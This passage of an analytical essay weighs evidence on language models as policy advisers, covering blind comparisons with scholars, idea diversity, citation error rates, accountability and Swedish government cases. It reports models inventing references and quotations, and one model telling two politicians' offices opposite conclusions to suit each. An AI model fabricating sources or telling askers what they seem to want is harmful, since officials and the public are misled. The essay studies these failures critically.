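Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, ran the most direct test. From the 61 papers that the *Chinese Social Security Review* published in 2024, they discarded those with no new findings or only thin recommendations, then picked ten of the remaining 28. They removed each paper's policy recommendations and gave the rest to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, both without web search. Each model wrote its own recommendations from the paper's evidence.

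Three specialists then ranked the three sets of recommendations for each paper without knowing who had written them. Models tend to write in bullet points and scholars in paragraphs, which would have revealed who wrote which set. The researchers therefore had DeepSeek-R1 condense the human recommendations into bullet points, and other people checked that the meaning had not changed.

| | First | Second | Third |
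|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Human researchers | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 9 |

If all three had been equally good, the chance of DeepSeek-R1 coming first at least nine times out of ten would have been about 1 in 2,800. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, though the rankings reflect the taste of three people.

The claim that DeepSeek-R1 was more innovative than the scholars has a narrower basis. Ke and colleagues sorted the specialists' comments under labels. "Innovative", one of the eight most common labels for praise, meant that a specialist had called a measure novel. Nobody searched for earlier versions of the measure, so the label shows only that it seemed new to the specialist. DeepSeek-R1 also did better than the scholars on concrete measures and numerical targets, but worse on practicality, quick results, and control of costs and risks. GPT-4o was often vague.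 For example, it recommended more care staff without mentioning that China was already three million short.

Some of the detail that helped DeepSeek-R1 was wrong. Its proposal on insurance for delivery riders said that Germany's "mini-jobs" exempt people earning under €520 a month from contributions, but Germany had raised that limit to €538 in January 2024. The proposal also said that a 2024 European Union directive treats platform workers as "quasi-employees" with partial social security rights. The directive creates no such category. It makes it easier for these workers to establish that they are ordinary employees. Specialists ranked this proposal first, but their task was to rank and comment, not to check facts.

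Ke and colleagues acknowledge that ten papers are too few for a full evaluation, that they had no interdisciplinary panel, and that their method can't measure the size of the differences. The setup also favoured the models. The scholars had already done the surveys and analysis, so the models only had to write the last step, and condensing the scholars' paragraphs probably removed some of their reasoning. Ke and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-R1's lead over GPT-4o to Chinese training data, but the lead could equally well come from DeepSeek-R1 reasoning at length before it answers, which GPT-4o does not do.

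### Choosing between homelessness policies

In *What Would an LLM Do?*, Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how language models judge policies rather than how they devise them. Their benchmark has 170 scenarios in which a charity must choose among four policies on homelessness. Forty scenarios are set in each of Barcelona, Johannesburg, Macau and South Bend, Indiana, and ten in no particular place. GPT-4.1 wrote nearly all the scenarios, including the policies, and researchers and local experts reviewed them. Six models then chose or ranked the options.

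Any two models made the same first choice about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, except for the smallest model, which agreed less with the others. Two human experts in each of three cities ranked the options in ten local scenarios, and they agreed with one another much less than the models did.

| First choices in common, per cent | The two experts | GPT-4.1 and the experts (average) |
|---|---|---|
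| Barcelona | 50 | 50 |
| Johannesburg | 50 | 55 |
| South Bend | 20 | 50 |

Random choices would match 25 per cent of the time. Each city had only ten scenarios, so the 20 per cent for South Bend means that its experts agreed on two. Still, GPT-4.1 agreed with the local experts at least as often as they agreed with each other.

The experts often preferred policies that offered skills training, peer support and a say in decisions, while GPT-4.1 tended to choose policies that protected people from immediate physical danger. For people living in their vehicles in South Bend, for example, an expert chose grants to help them move into stable rooms, and GPT-4.1 chose a monitored car park.

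Le Coz and colleagues also took three Barcelona scenarios in which GPT-4.1 and the experts had chosen different policies, and ran both choices through a simulation of 80 homeless people over two months. GPT-4.1's choices did slightly better overall. This is weak evidence, because DeepSeek-R1 had translated each policy into changes in the simulated people's behaviour, so the results partly reflect a language model's predictions about the policy's effects.

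### Drafts revised for simulated stakeholders

*Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, describes a prompt meant to improve a model's policy proposals through repeated revision. The prompt borrows from operations research, where some algorithms search for a good solution through many small improvements. The model drafts a policy, then plays a set of stakeholders who judge the draft against their own concerns and suggest changes. It keeps the changes that improve overall satisfaction, writes a new draft and repeats the process.

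The researchers used this method to write a strategy for reducing violent crime. They found the result much more detailed and closer to the evidence than what the model wrote when simply asked for a strategy. They did not compare it with a strategy by police or criminologists. RAND calls the work a "very small-scale pilot" and says such drafts are suitable only for starting a discussion. The model also invented the stakeholders, so a draft that satisfied all of them might not satisfy any real residents.

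A search in December 2026 found few tests of current models on policy proposals. Most recent work measures related skills. *PolicyLLM* (2026) tests how well models understand Chinese and American policy, and Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, examine how they handle policy research. Lucău and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, had six models predict the reasons for 15 bills in the Romanian Senate and compared the answers with the official explanations. *PoliCon*, which draws on 2,225 records of European Parliament deliberations, comes closer to testing proposals because it asks models to draft resolutions that parties with conflicting positions in the parliament could accept. A blind comparison between a late-2026 model and human experts is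 still needed, and would require little besides the experts' time.

### Ideas for products

There is more evidence on idea generation in general. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 product ideas from American business students with 200 from GPT-4. The students wrote theirs in 2021, before chatbots were common, for a course that asked for products college students would buy for $50 or less. GPT-4 received the same instructions, but for half of its ideas the prompt also included six successful ideas from earlier courses.

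About 20 young Americans rated how likely they would be to buy each product, and another group rated how novel it was. The researchers converted both ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

Idea diversity, meaning how much the ideas in a set differ, needs a separate measure. Software turned each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which researchers treat as an arrow in space. The similarity of two ideas is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the ideas have nothing in common. For example, an adjustable book holder and a laptop stand are similar, while a water bottle strap differs greatly from both.

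| | Students | GPT-4, same instructions | GPT-4, shown good examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Average purchase intent | 40.4 | 46.4 | 49.3 |
| Ideas among the best 40 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Average novelty | 40.6 | 36.7 | 36.1 |
| Average similarity | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to be in the top tenth. GPT-4's writing style doesn't seem to explain the difference. When it rewrote the students' ideas in its own style, purchase intent rose by less than one point, which could easily be due to chance.

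The students' ideas were a little more novel and much more varied. Terwiesch and colleagues also reanalysed data from three earlier studies and found less variety in the machine ideas in all three. But the further a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 had suggested, the fewer people wanted to buy it.

That is more reassuring for a shop than for a council, because shoppers can ignore a product they dislike, while a policy also binds people who would never have chosen it. First impressions of a policy can also mislead. Stockholm's congestion charge was unpopular before its 2006 trial but gained majority support once people had lived with it.

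Newer models and different prompts closed much of the diversity gap between machine-generated and human proposals. Diversity here is 1 minus the average similarity, so a higher score means more varied proposals.

| Source of 100 ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, given random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
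| GPT-4o | 0.679 |
| Original GPT-4 | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o, told twice to make each idea bolder | 0.575 |
| o3-mini | 0.495 |
| GPT-4o, one idea in each of 100 separate sessions | 0.452 |

The pooled set was statistically indistinguishable from the students' ideas. The personas were ordinary people, such as a nursing student on night shifts. Asking for bolder ideas backfired because GPT-4o kept adding the same supposedly bold features, especially scents. A newer model isn't always more varied, as o3-mini kept proposing desk organisers even though it came out almost two years after the original GPT-4.

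The newest model in these tests dates from February 2025. Terwiesch and colleagues measured purchase intent only for the original GPT-4, so it is unclear whether the more varied sets were as appealing.

### Research ideas before and after execution

Purchase intent and expert rankings both measure how good an idea looks before anyone carries it out. Si and co-authors first ran a blind study comparing research ideas from experts with those from a system that generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Reviewers judged the machine ideas more novel. In a later study, Si and co-authors had people carry the ideas out.

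*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) recruited 43 researchers to execute randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from the system. Reviewers then scored the finished projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the changes in score, on a ten-point scale.

| Change after execution | Machine ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
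| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before execution, reviewers expected the machine ideas to be more effective, scoring them 6.00 against 4.83 for the human ideas. Afterwards the machine ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. The machine ideas' expected advantage in effectiveness disappeared after execution, but the experiment doesn't show that the human ideas were better, because the final difference is not statistically significant.

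The specialists in the Chinese study were reviewing plans, so they had to speculate about results that reviewers of a finished project could have looked at. They did note that DeepSeek-R1's proposals would be costly and hard to implement, faults that tend to matter more once a policy begins. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) describes a similar pattern in early studies of research ideas, where the models' ideas seemed highly novel but were often less feasible than human ones.

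Research projects resemble policy only loosely. A researcher can finish a project in months and measure the result, and the people it affects rarely organise against it. The study is from mid-2025, and newer models may be better at anticipating what will go wrong. A council could run a small version of this test by piloting two proposals, one from a model and one from its housing staff, but two pilots would be weak evidence about models in general.

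### Similar answers from different models

Pooling ideas from several companies' models increases variety only if those models tend to suggest different things. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that they often don't. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, such as a request for a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. The main paper covers 25 models. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models' answers were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen produced the same motto, word for word.

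Jiang and colleagues did not provide a baseline for these numbers. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that 20 to 32 per cent of answer pairs with different ideas still scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared topic and format do not explain all of the similarity. But Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers to the same requests, and people asked for a motto about success might also repeat one another.

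The best-known example in the original study is a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated it with 15 newer models, and 80 per cent of the 750 answers compared time to a river. They also tried 11 other topics, and the answers about time were among the least varied. Answers varied more when the prompt encouraged variety. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but leave open whether one exists.

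The product study has a human baseline, so it gives firmer evidence that models can be less varied than people. However, that baseline is a group of 50 students, and a single student asked for 200 ideas might also have kept returning to desk organisers. A group is still the right comparison for policy, since many people normally contribute proposals to a public debate.

### Many offices with the same proposal

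A councillor who needs one workable scheme may not care whether the model gives the same scheme to everyone. The trouble starts when many councils ask. Suppose a model recommends one housing scheme 60 per cent of the time, a second 20 per cent, and two others 10 per cent each. The probability that two councils receive the same recommendation is

0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.42

even though the model knows four schemes.

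Adopting the same scheme everywhere can do harm even if the scheme is good. Suppose ten councils each adopt a scheme with a 60 per cent chance of working, and that a scheme which works in one place works everywhere. On average six councils succeed, whether they choose the same scheme or ten different ones. But if they all choose the same one, there is a 40 per cent chance that all ten fail, compared with about one in 9,500 (0.4¹⁰) if they choose ten different schemes whose chances are independent. With different schemes, the councils that fail can also copy one that worked, whereas councils that all adopted the same scheme have no other approach to copy or compare it with.

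AlgorithmWatch warns that when officials prompt chatbots in similar ways, an apparent consensus may only reflect the similarity of the answers. A minister would reasonably take a recommendation more seriously if it came from three departments, but if all three asked the same model, the minister has in effect received only one opinion.

The separate sessions in the product study are the closest experimental parallel to many offices asking one model, and they produced the least variety. A model that writes 100 ideas in one conversation has its earlier ideas in context and can avoid repeating them, but each new session starts from the same likely answers. Real offices would get more varied answers because they use different products, word their questions differently and can add local facts. In the homelessness study, telling models to consider Johannesburg's circumstances changed their choices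 and brought them closer to the local expert's.

Governments copied one another long before chatbots, often through the same consultants, and some policies work better when every government adopts them. Nobody has measured whether offices that use language models propose a narrower range of policies than they did before.

The order in which people and models contribute may matter too. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) had 486 people think of new uses for car sensors and refine their ideas, most with a model's help. The ideas improved in quality but became more alike when the model rewrote them. They also improved, and stayed varied, when the model provided only questions or suggestions. A second experiment on product ideas, with 640 people, supported the findings. Councillors who draft a scheme first and then use a model to generate questions about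 it may therefore produce more varied schemes than those who ask the model for one.

### The tariff formula of April 2025

People often cite one national policy as an example of a government taking its proposal from a chatbot. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced new tariffs on most of America's trading partners, and observers soon worked out how it had calculated the rates. For a country with a large surplus in its trade in goods with the United States, the rule was

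tariff = ½ × (US imports from the country − US exports to it) / US imports from the country

If the United States buys $100 million of goods from a country and sells it $40 million, the deficit is 60 per cent of imports and the tariff is 30 per cent. The rule is hardest on poor countries that export to America but can afford few American goods. Lesotho, in southern Africa, faced a rate of 50 per cent.

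According to AlgorithmWatch, several chatbots gave this formula when people asked how to solve trade deficits, but warned that it was extremely simplistic and risky. The group suggests that the administration took the answer and ignored the warnings, but calls this example of a chatbot's influence "admittedly unprovable".

No one has shown that anyone in the administration asked a chatbot, and AlgorithmWatch cites no prompt, chat log or official's account. The match between the formula and the chatbots' answers is weak evidence, because dividing the deficit by imports is about the simplest way to turn a trade deficit into a tariff. If an official using a chatbot would arrive at the formula 80 per cent of the time, and one looking for a simple method without a chatbot would do so 50 per cent of the time, the match multiplies the odds that a chatbot was involved by only 1.6 (0.8/0.5).

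The observers also knew the formula before they tested the chatbots, so their questions may have steered the answers. A chatbot with web search could have found the formula in news about the tariffs. A better test would repeatedly put neutral questions about trade deficits to models without web search whose training data ended before April 2025. If they still gave the formula, that would show how readily different models converge on one policy, but not where the administration got the formula.

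## Whether these faults disqualify a model from policy debate

Officials have to get advice from someone, and every adviser makes mistakes. Anyone who calls language models unsuited to policy debate is comparing them, at least implicitly, with the people and documents that debates already rely on. Human error rates are hard to find for politics but much easier to find for medicine, where researchers have been checking one another's citations for forty years.

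### How often people misreport their sources

In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies that checked 32,074 citations, mostly in journal articles, against the works cited. They estimate that 16.9 per cent of citations misreport the source and that 8.0 per cent do so seriously. In one serious case, authors wrote that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited works that never mention the condition. In a minor case, authors reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients as "42 patients". The error rate has not improved since the 1980s.

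If each citation has an 8 per cent chance of a serious error, and the errors are independent, a paper with 30 citations has a 92 per cent chance of containing at least one. A rule that excluded every source with an unsupported reference would therefore exclude most of the medical literature.

The estimate is less precise than its decimals suggest. Studies vary so much that the next one could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5 to 46 per cent. The rate also depends on how errors are counted. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, put it at 25.4 per cent, but got 17.0 per cent from the same 28 studies when they allowed for papers that cite one work several times. Many of the studies also count citing a review article instead of the original research as an error, though most readers would forgive it.

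People seldom invent references outright. Careless human authors usually misreport a work that exists, which a reader can at least open. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* describes a check of 97.1 million references in papers from 2023 to early 2026, which found 4,046 fabricated ones, or about one in 24,000. Chatbots probably produced some of these, because the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. The audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, so it may have missed many fabrications, but the rates for models without web search are far too high for this omission to explain the difference.

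For misreporting, the gap between people and models depends on which figures one picks.

| Material | Fault | Unit | Rate, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published medical texts | Source misreported | Citation | 16.9 |
| Published medical texts | Source seriously misreported | Citation | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with web search, hard research questions | Content not supported by source | Claim | 51.6 |
| Models that opened the pages they cited | Unfaithful to source | Citation | About 2 |
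| Four AI assistants, news questions | Significant sourcing problem | Answer | 31 |

The table does not allow a fair comparison between models and medical researchers, although one could use it to argue that models are six times worse or four times better. Medical authors choose their own claims, write about their own field and have months to do it. Co-authors, reviewers and editors then read the result. The models wrote first drafts within minutes, and the questions in the HalluHard test were hard by design. A fair comparison would give a housing officer and a model the same questions and an hour to answer them, and have the same judges check both sets of footnotes.

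There is no usable error rate for politicians. The *Washington Post* counted 30,573 false or misleading claims by Donald Trump during his first term, about 21 a day, but nobody counted the accurate ones. Fact-checkers also choose statements that look doubtful, so the share they rate false is a poor measure of a politician's overall accuracy. Nobody has the figures to tell whether the councillor's colleagues are more or less reliable than a chatbot.

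Expert advisers have a clearer record in forecasting, because their predictions can be checked against what happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over two decades and found that, on average, they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. The forecasting site Metaculus now runs such tests with people and models side by side. Ben Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters led the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points about a year before the spring 2026 round.

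This is the best evidence that a model can match good human advisers at a task that matters for policy. It is also evidence that fabrication is not a general sign of poor judgement, since these systems use the same technology that produces invented references. But Metaculus questions are about events that happen or don't within a few months, whereas the effects of a rent cap take years to appear and are hard to isolate.

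### The case for exclusion

Critics who want to keep models out can concede all of this, because their best argument is that a model cannot be held accountable for what it says. The British ministerial code expects ministers who knowingly mislead parliament to offer their resignation. Witnesses before the Australian Senate must have reasonable grounds to believe the evidence they give. A councillor who invents a figure risks losing the trust of people whose votes they will need next month. A language model has no seat or reputation to lose, and it will not be there to answer for the Halvorsen and Pike citation when somebody checks it.

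People seem to be more careful when they have to answer for their claims. Before the 2012 American elections, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran an experiment with 1,169 state legislators in nine states. They sent some of the legislators letters about the damage that a bad rating from fact-checkers could do. Those who were sent the letters were less likely to receive a negative rating or have their accuracy questioned in public. Very few legislators in any group received either kind of criticism, so the result rests on small numbers.

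The councillor still answers for whatever they read out, but may not know enough to explain a claim, defend it or withdraw it. A human researcher can say where a figure came from and why they trusted it. A model without a record of its searches may generate an explanation the same way it generated the reference.

False claims also take much less effort to make than to check. In 2013 the programmer Alberto Brandolini proposed, half seriously, that refuting nonsense takes ten times the effort of producing it. Models have probably raised that ratio. In an afternoon, a model could draft 247 submissions, the number received by the Australian inquiry into climate misinformation. If each submission had 20 references and a clerk needed ten minutes to check whether each one supported its claim, the job would take 823 hours, or about 22 working weeks.

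The person who skips the checking rarely suffers the consequences. In the official cases, an academic, a local news site, opposing lawyers and a woman on parole had to find errors they hadn't made. A committee without the resources to check also has poor alternatives. It can trust everything or discount submissions from people it doesn't know, which would mostly hurt small groups and private citizens.

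This is a strong argument against unchecked references but a weaker one against models. A submission that a person wrote carelessly takes the clerk just as much work per reference. Models do change the number of submissions and how plausible the bad ones look. A link checker can remove most dead links before anyone submits the text.

Exclusion would also be hard to enforce, because a ban that relied on people disclosing their use of AI would mostly restrict those who are honest about it. When a submission containing false AI-written claims about a company appeared on the Australian parliament's website, Senate clerk Richard Pye said it had seemed plausible and raised no obvious red flags. iTnews reports that he also warned against automatically dismissing AI-assisted submissions, because the technology can help people without the usual skills bring their case to parliament. Chalmers University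 of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* describes Swedish members of parliament who use AI without disclosing it.

### The case for limited use

In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) makes the fullest case for allowing models into policy debate. He imagines an assembly of several hundred representatives who consult experts, deliberate and then vote. Models would replace the human experts but have no part in the deliberation or voting. Without claiming that models are reliable, he argues that human experts also misremember, overstate their certainty and serve their own interests, and that democratic procedures developed partly to cope with such people.

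He expects practical benefits. An expert gives a committee one hearing and a written report, while a model can answer every member's questions at any hour, in plain language and across several disciplines. Each member could also explore the issue separately before the parties settle their positions. These benefits would matter most to members without a research staff and to countries with few specialists.

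Špecián relies on two safeguards against bad advice. In deliberation, members must give reasons for their claims, and others can challenge them. Voting then deals with errors that survive, because random mistakes by different members tend to cancel out. If 101 members vote on a factual question and each independently has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time.

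The independence is essential. If 30 of the 101 members follow the same model, and the model is also right 55 per cent of the time, the majority's chance of being right falls from 84 per cent to about 55 per cent. When the model is wrong, the other 71 members almost never cast enough correct votes to outweigh its followers. The model's answer in effect determines the assembly's decision, although seven members in ten never consulted it. If the model were right 90 per cent of the time, the majority would do better than it does with independent votes, but the gain would come from the model's accuracy and the vote would add no protection against its errors.

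Špecián expects the errors that remain after deliberation to be mostly random. This is plausible for invented references, since models tend to invent different ones each time. It is less plausible for the policy a model recommends most often or its usual framing of an issue, because different models often give similar answers. Špecián proposes using several models trained on different data and treating disagreement among them as a warning. This should work well against fabrication, since Naser found that titles supplied by several models were nearly always real.

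To catch advice that is accurate but one-sided, Špecián suggests having models argue against each other and write dissenting opinions, a practice the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk recommends for human expert bodies. This seems better than asking models for a verdict, because the councillor can judge most objections to a rent cap by reading them.

Deliberation is the weaker of the two safeguards. It catches a false claim only if someone present knows better or has looked it up, and listeners in the persuasion experiments hardly noticed when claims were inaccurate. A national parliament has an opposition with researchers and a motive to check claims, but a council of twelve part-time members may have neither. *Machine Advisors* is also a conceptual paper, and Špecián himself calls for experiments with simulated assemblies.

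In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue that models should be kept well clear of formal decisions but have a role in the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information, organise and hold leaders to account. They would object to using models in formal decisions even if models stopped making things up. They think some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves and not only for the decisions they produce, so automating them loses something however good the output is. They also think that people who disagree deeply and have unequal power need procedures they can see are fair.

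Their boundary is awkward when the concern is fabrication. An invented reference is most likely to go unchallenged in the informal sphere, because citizens at home have no clerk or opposing counsel to look it up. An error there usually does less direct damage than one in a parole decision, but it can spread further.

Some tasks avoid most of this trouble because they depend little on recalled facts. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) describes the best-known experiment, the "Habermas Machine". Members of small groups in Britain each wrote down their view on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system picked the draft with the broadest predicted support, and the first model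 revised it in response to the members' criticisms.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards. The preference is modest, and the mediators were not professionals. More importantly here, participants could tell whether a statement reflected their own opinions without consulting any sources. However, the system did not check facts, so a group could still agree on a statement with a false premise.

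Fish and colleagues later went further in *Generative Social Choice*, which Lazar and Manuali discuss, by having GPT-4 write new statements that it predicted would attract more support than those the participants had proposed. In a test on abortion policy, the method gave each participant a statement meant to represent them, and 84 per cent said theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Other projects train a model to predict a citizen's preferences and vote on that person's behalf. These projects remove the check that made the Habermas Machine fairly safe, because the citizen no longer sees and corrects each statement.

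### The Swedish prime minister's second opinion

In August 2025, the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, gave both sides a real case when he told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used AI tools for a second opinion. Thanh Danh (2025), in *AI in government?*, quotes the questions Kristersson had in mind: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?"

The two questions carry different risks. Asked what other governments have done, a model may invent a Danish reform or an evaluation of it. Kristersson's officials could check the answer, if they knew he had relied on it. The question of whether to think the opposite calls for an argument, which he can assess for himself. By Špecián's standard this second use is close to ideal, provided that the model really offers a different view.

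A prime minister who describes his own plan to a model and then asks for a second opinion could easily have his own view repeated to him. AlgorithmWatch asked a model to reply to two emails about AI regulation, one from the office of a centre-left German politician and one from that of a centre-right politician. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model told the first office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and the second that it favoured caution, each time with medium confidence. The emails also stated different worries, so the politicians' names may not have caused the reversal, and AlgorithmWatch found no such effect in some other tests.

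The objections in Sweden were mostly about authority. PC Gamer's *'We didn't vote for ChatGPT'* takes its title from a remark by Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University. She argued that a chatbot can't give a meaningful opinion on political ideas and only reflects the views of those who built it. She also worried that relying on AI for simple things would make people overconfident in it. Kristersson's spokesman replied that no sensitive information went into the tools.

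Swedes didn't vote for Kristersson's human advisers either, but he can dismiss them, and a parliamentary committee or a journalist can ask what they recommended and whose interests they serve. None of this is possible with a private chat unless the user keeps a record and releases it. The public learned of Kristersson's habit because he mentioned it in an interview. Dignum's slogan is therefore a better argument for keeping records than for a ban.

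Researchers partly tested her claim about the builders' views before the 2026 Swedish election. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes how they had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues and compared the texts with the parties' positions. Five models usually came out near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, differed markedly on migration, crime and gender. So a builder's choices can show up in the text, but most models did not favour any one party. The middle is also a political position, and a model that stays there is not very useful to a prime minister who has asked for the complete opposite view.

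In a speech on 27 June 2025 at Almedalen, Sweden's main political festival, Kristersson's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, attributed a fabricated quote about men's power to the journalist Elina Pahnke. The Local's *Sweden's Deputy PM admits to using fake AI quote in landmark speech* (2025) calls the speech arguably Busch's most high-profile of the year. The OECD's *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology* (2025) names ChatGPT as the source of the quote, but that summary is AI-generated.

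This case supports both sides. Busch took responsibility for the words and apologized publicly, which is what holding users accountable should produce. But the admission came about seven weeks after the speech, when the quotation had already misrepresented a named opponent to a national audience.

Sweden eventually restricted the tools for a different reason. Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026) reports that government employees could no longer use the browser versions from 26 October 2026 because of concerns about data security. Enikos' *Σουηδία* (2026), a Greek news report, adds that the government preferred Microsoft's Copilot, under a special security agreement. Copilot also runs on language models, so the ban does not address false references.

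### Rules that make the user answer

American student debate has long had rules on invented evidence. In competitive policy debate, teams argue for and against a government plan and read out quoted passages, known as cards, with full references. The National Speech and Debate Association, the main national body for school debate, holds debaters responsible for all the evidence they introduce. Evidence counts as nonexistent if the debater can't produce the original source when an opponent asks for it, or if the source doesn't contain the passage. If a judge upholds a formal challenge, the offending team loses the round and gets no speaker points. The accusers lose the round if the judge finds the challenge unfounded, which discourages frivolous ones.

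College debate rules also treat a nonexistent source, or a passage missing from the cited source, as fabrication. The school association has applied the same principle to chatbots. Students may use one to find evidence, but they can't cite its output and must be able to show the original source.

These rules put the burden on the speaker, as the exclusion camp wants, without banning the tool. The speaker must have the source in hand before speaking, and one fabrication can outweigh an hour of good argument. But the rules depend on a trained opponent, a judge who can stop the proceedings, and text that both sides can inspect at once, and most policy debates lack these conditions. It is unclear how much fabrication the rules prevent, since judges rule only on evidence that somebody challenges. A team can also follow the rules and still quote very selectively.

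Parliaments have weaker versions. A submitter who never looked up a reference would arguably breach the Australian Senate's requirement of reasonable grounds, but the academics who relied on Bard apologised and were not punished. Parliamentary staff there see a pop-up reminder to check AI results carefully, but it doesn't apply to text that outsiders send in. The Swedish researchers call for more transparency about AI in motions. An "AI-assisted" label would help readers decide which texts to check more closely, but it wouldn't identify the false sentences in them. Minerva Suvanto, the Swedish study's lead author, points out that polished AI text makes errors harder to spot even for the people who submit it.

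Guidance for officials is often even vaguer. AlgorithmWatch notes that Britain's AI Playbook tells officials to review and validate AI output but assumes they can identify what the AI contributed. Germany's federal guidelines call for human oversight, which a supervisor could technically provide by skimming a brief and approving it. They also leave each authority to decide which steps can use AI. A Swiss body goes further and says officials must be able to justify any decision based on generative AI at any time. That is close to the debaters' rule, but AlgorithmWatch asks how officials are supposed to do this.

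Contracts can set more exact requirements, because the client can withhold payment. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency offers model clauses that require suppliers to disclose their use of AI and hold them responsible for the work. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund for its welfare review only after a reader had found the errors. A contract could also require the consultant to submit the source passage for each reference with the report. The client could then check a footnote in minutes, and a consultant who had no source would be unable to supply the passage.

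Experience in the courts suggests that penalties alone may not be enough to prevent fabricated citations. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over cases that ChatGPT had invented. Lawyers already had a duty to check their citations, and the fine made headlines around the world. Even so, by the end of 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed several hundred court cases involving AI fabrications, many from people representing themselves. These cases show that sanctions leave many offenders undeterred, but not that sanctions fail, since courts handle millions of filings. People who appear in court once have little professional reputation to protect, and the same is true of many who write to a parliamentary committee.

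A committee could still borrow from the debaters by checking a few references at random and returning the whole submission if any is faulty. If four of a submission's 20 references are faulty, a clerk who checks five will find at least one of the four about 72 per cent of the time. For the 247 submissions to the climate inquiry, this would take about 206 hours, compared with 823 to check every reference. A single faulty reference would be missed three times in four, so the penalty would have to be severe enough to make submitters check all 20 themselves.
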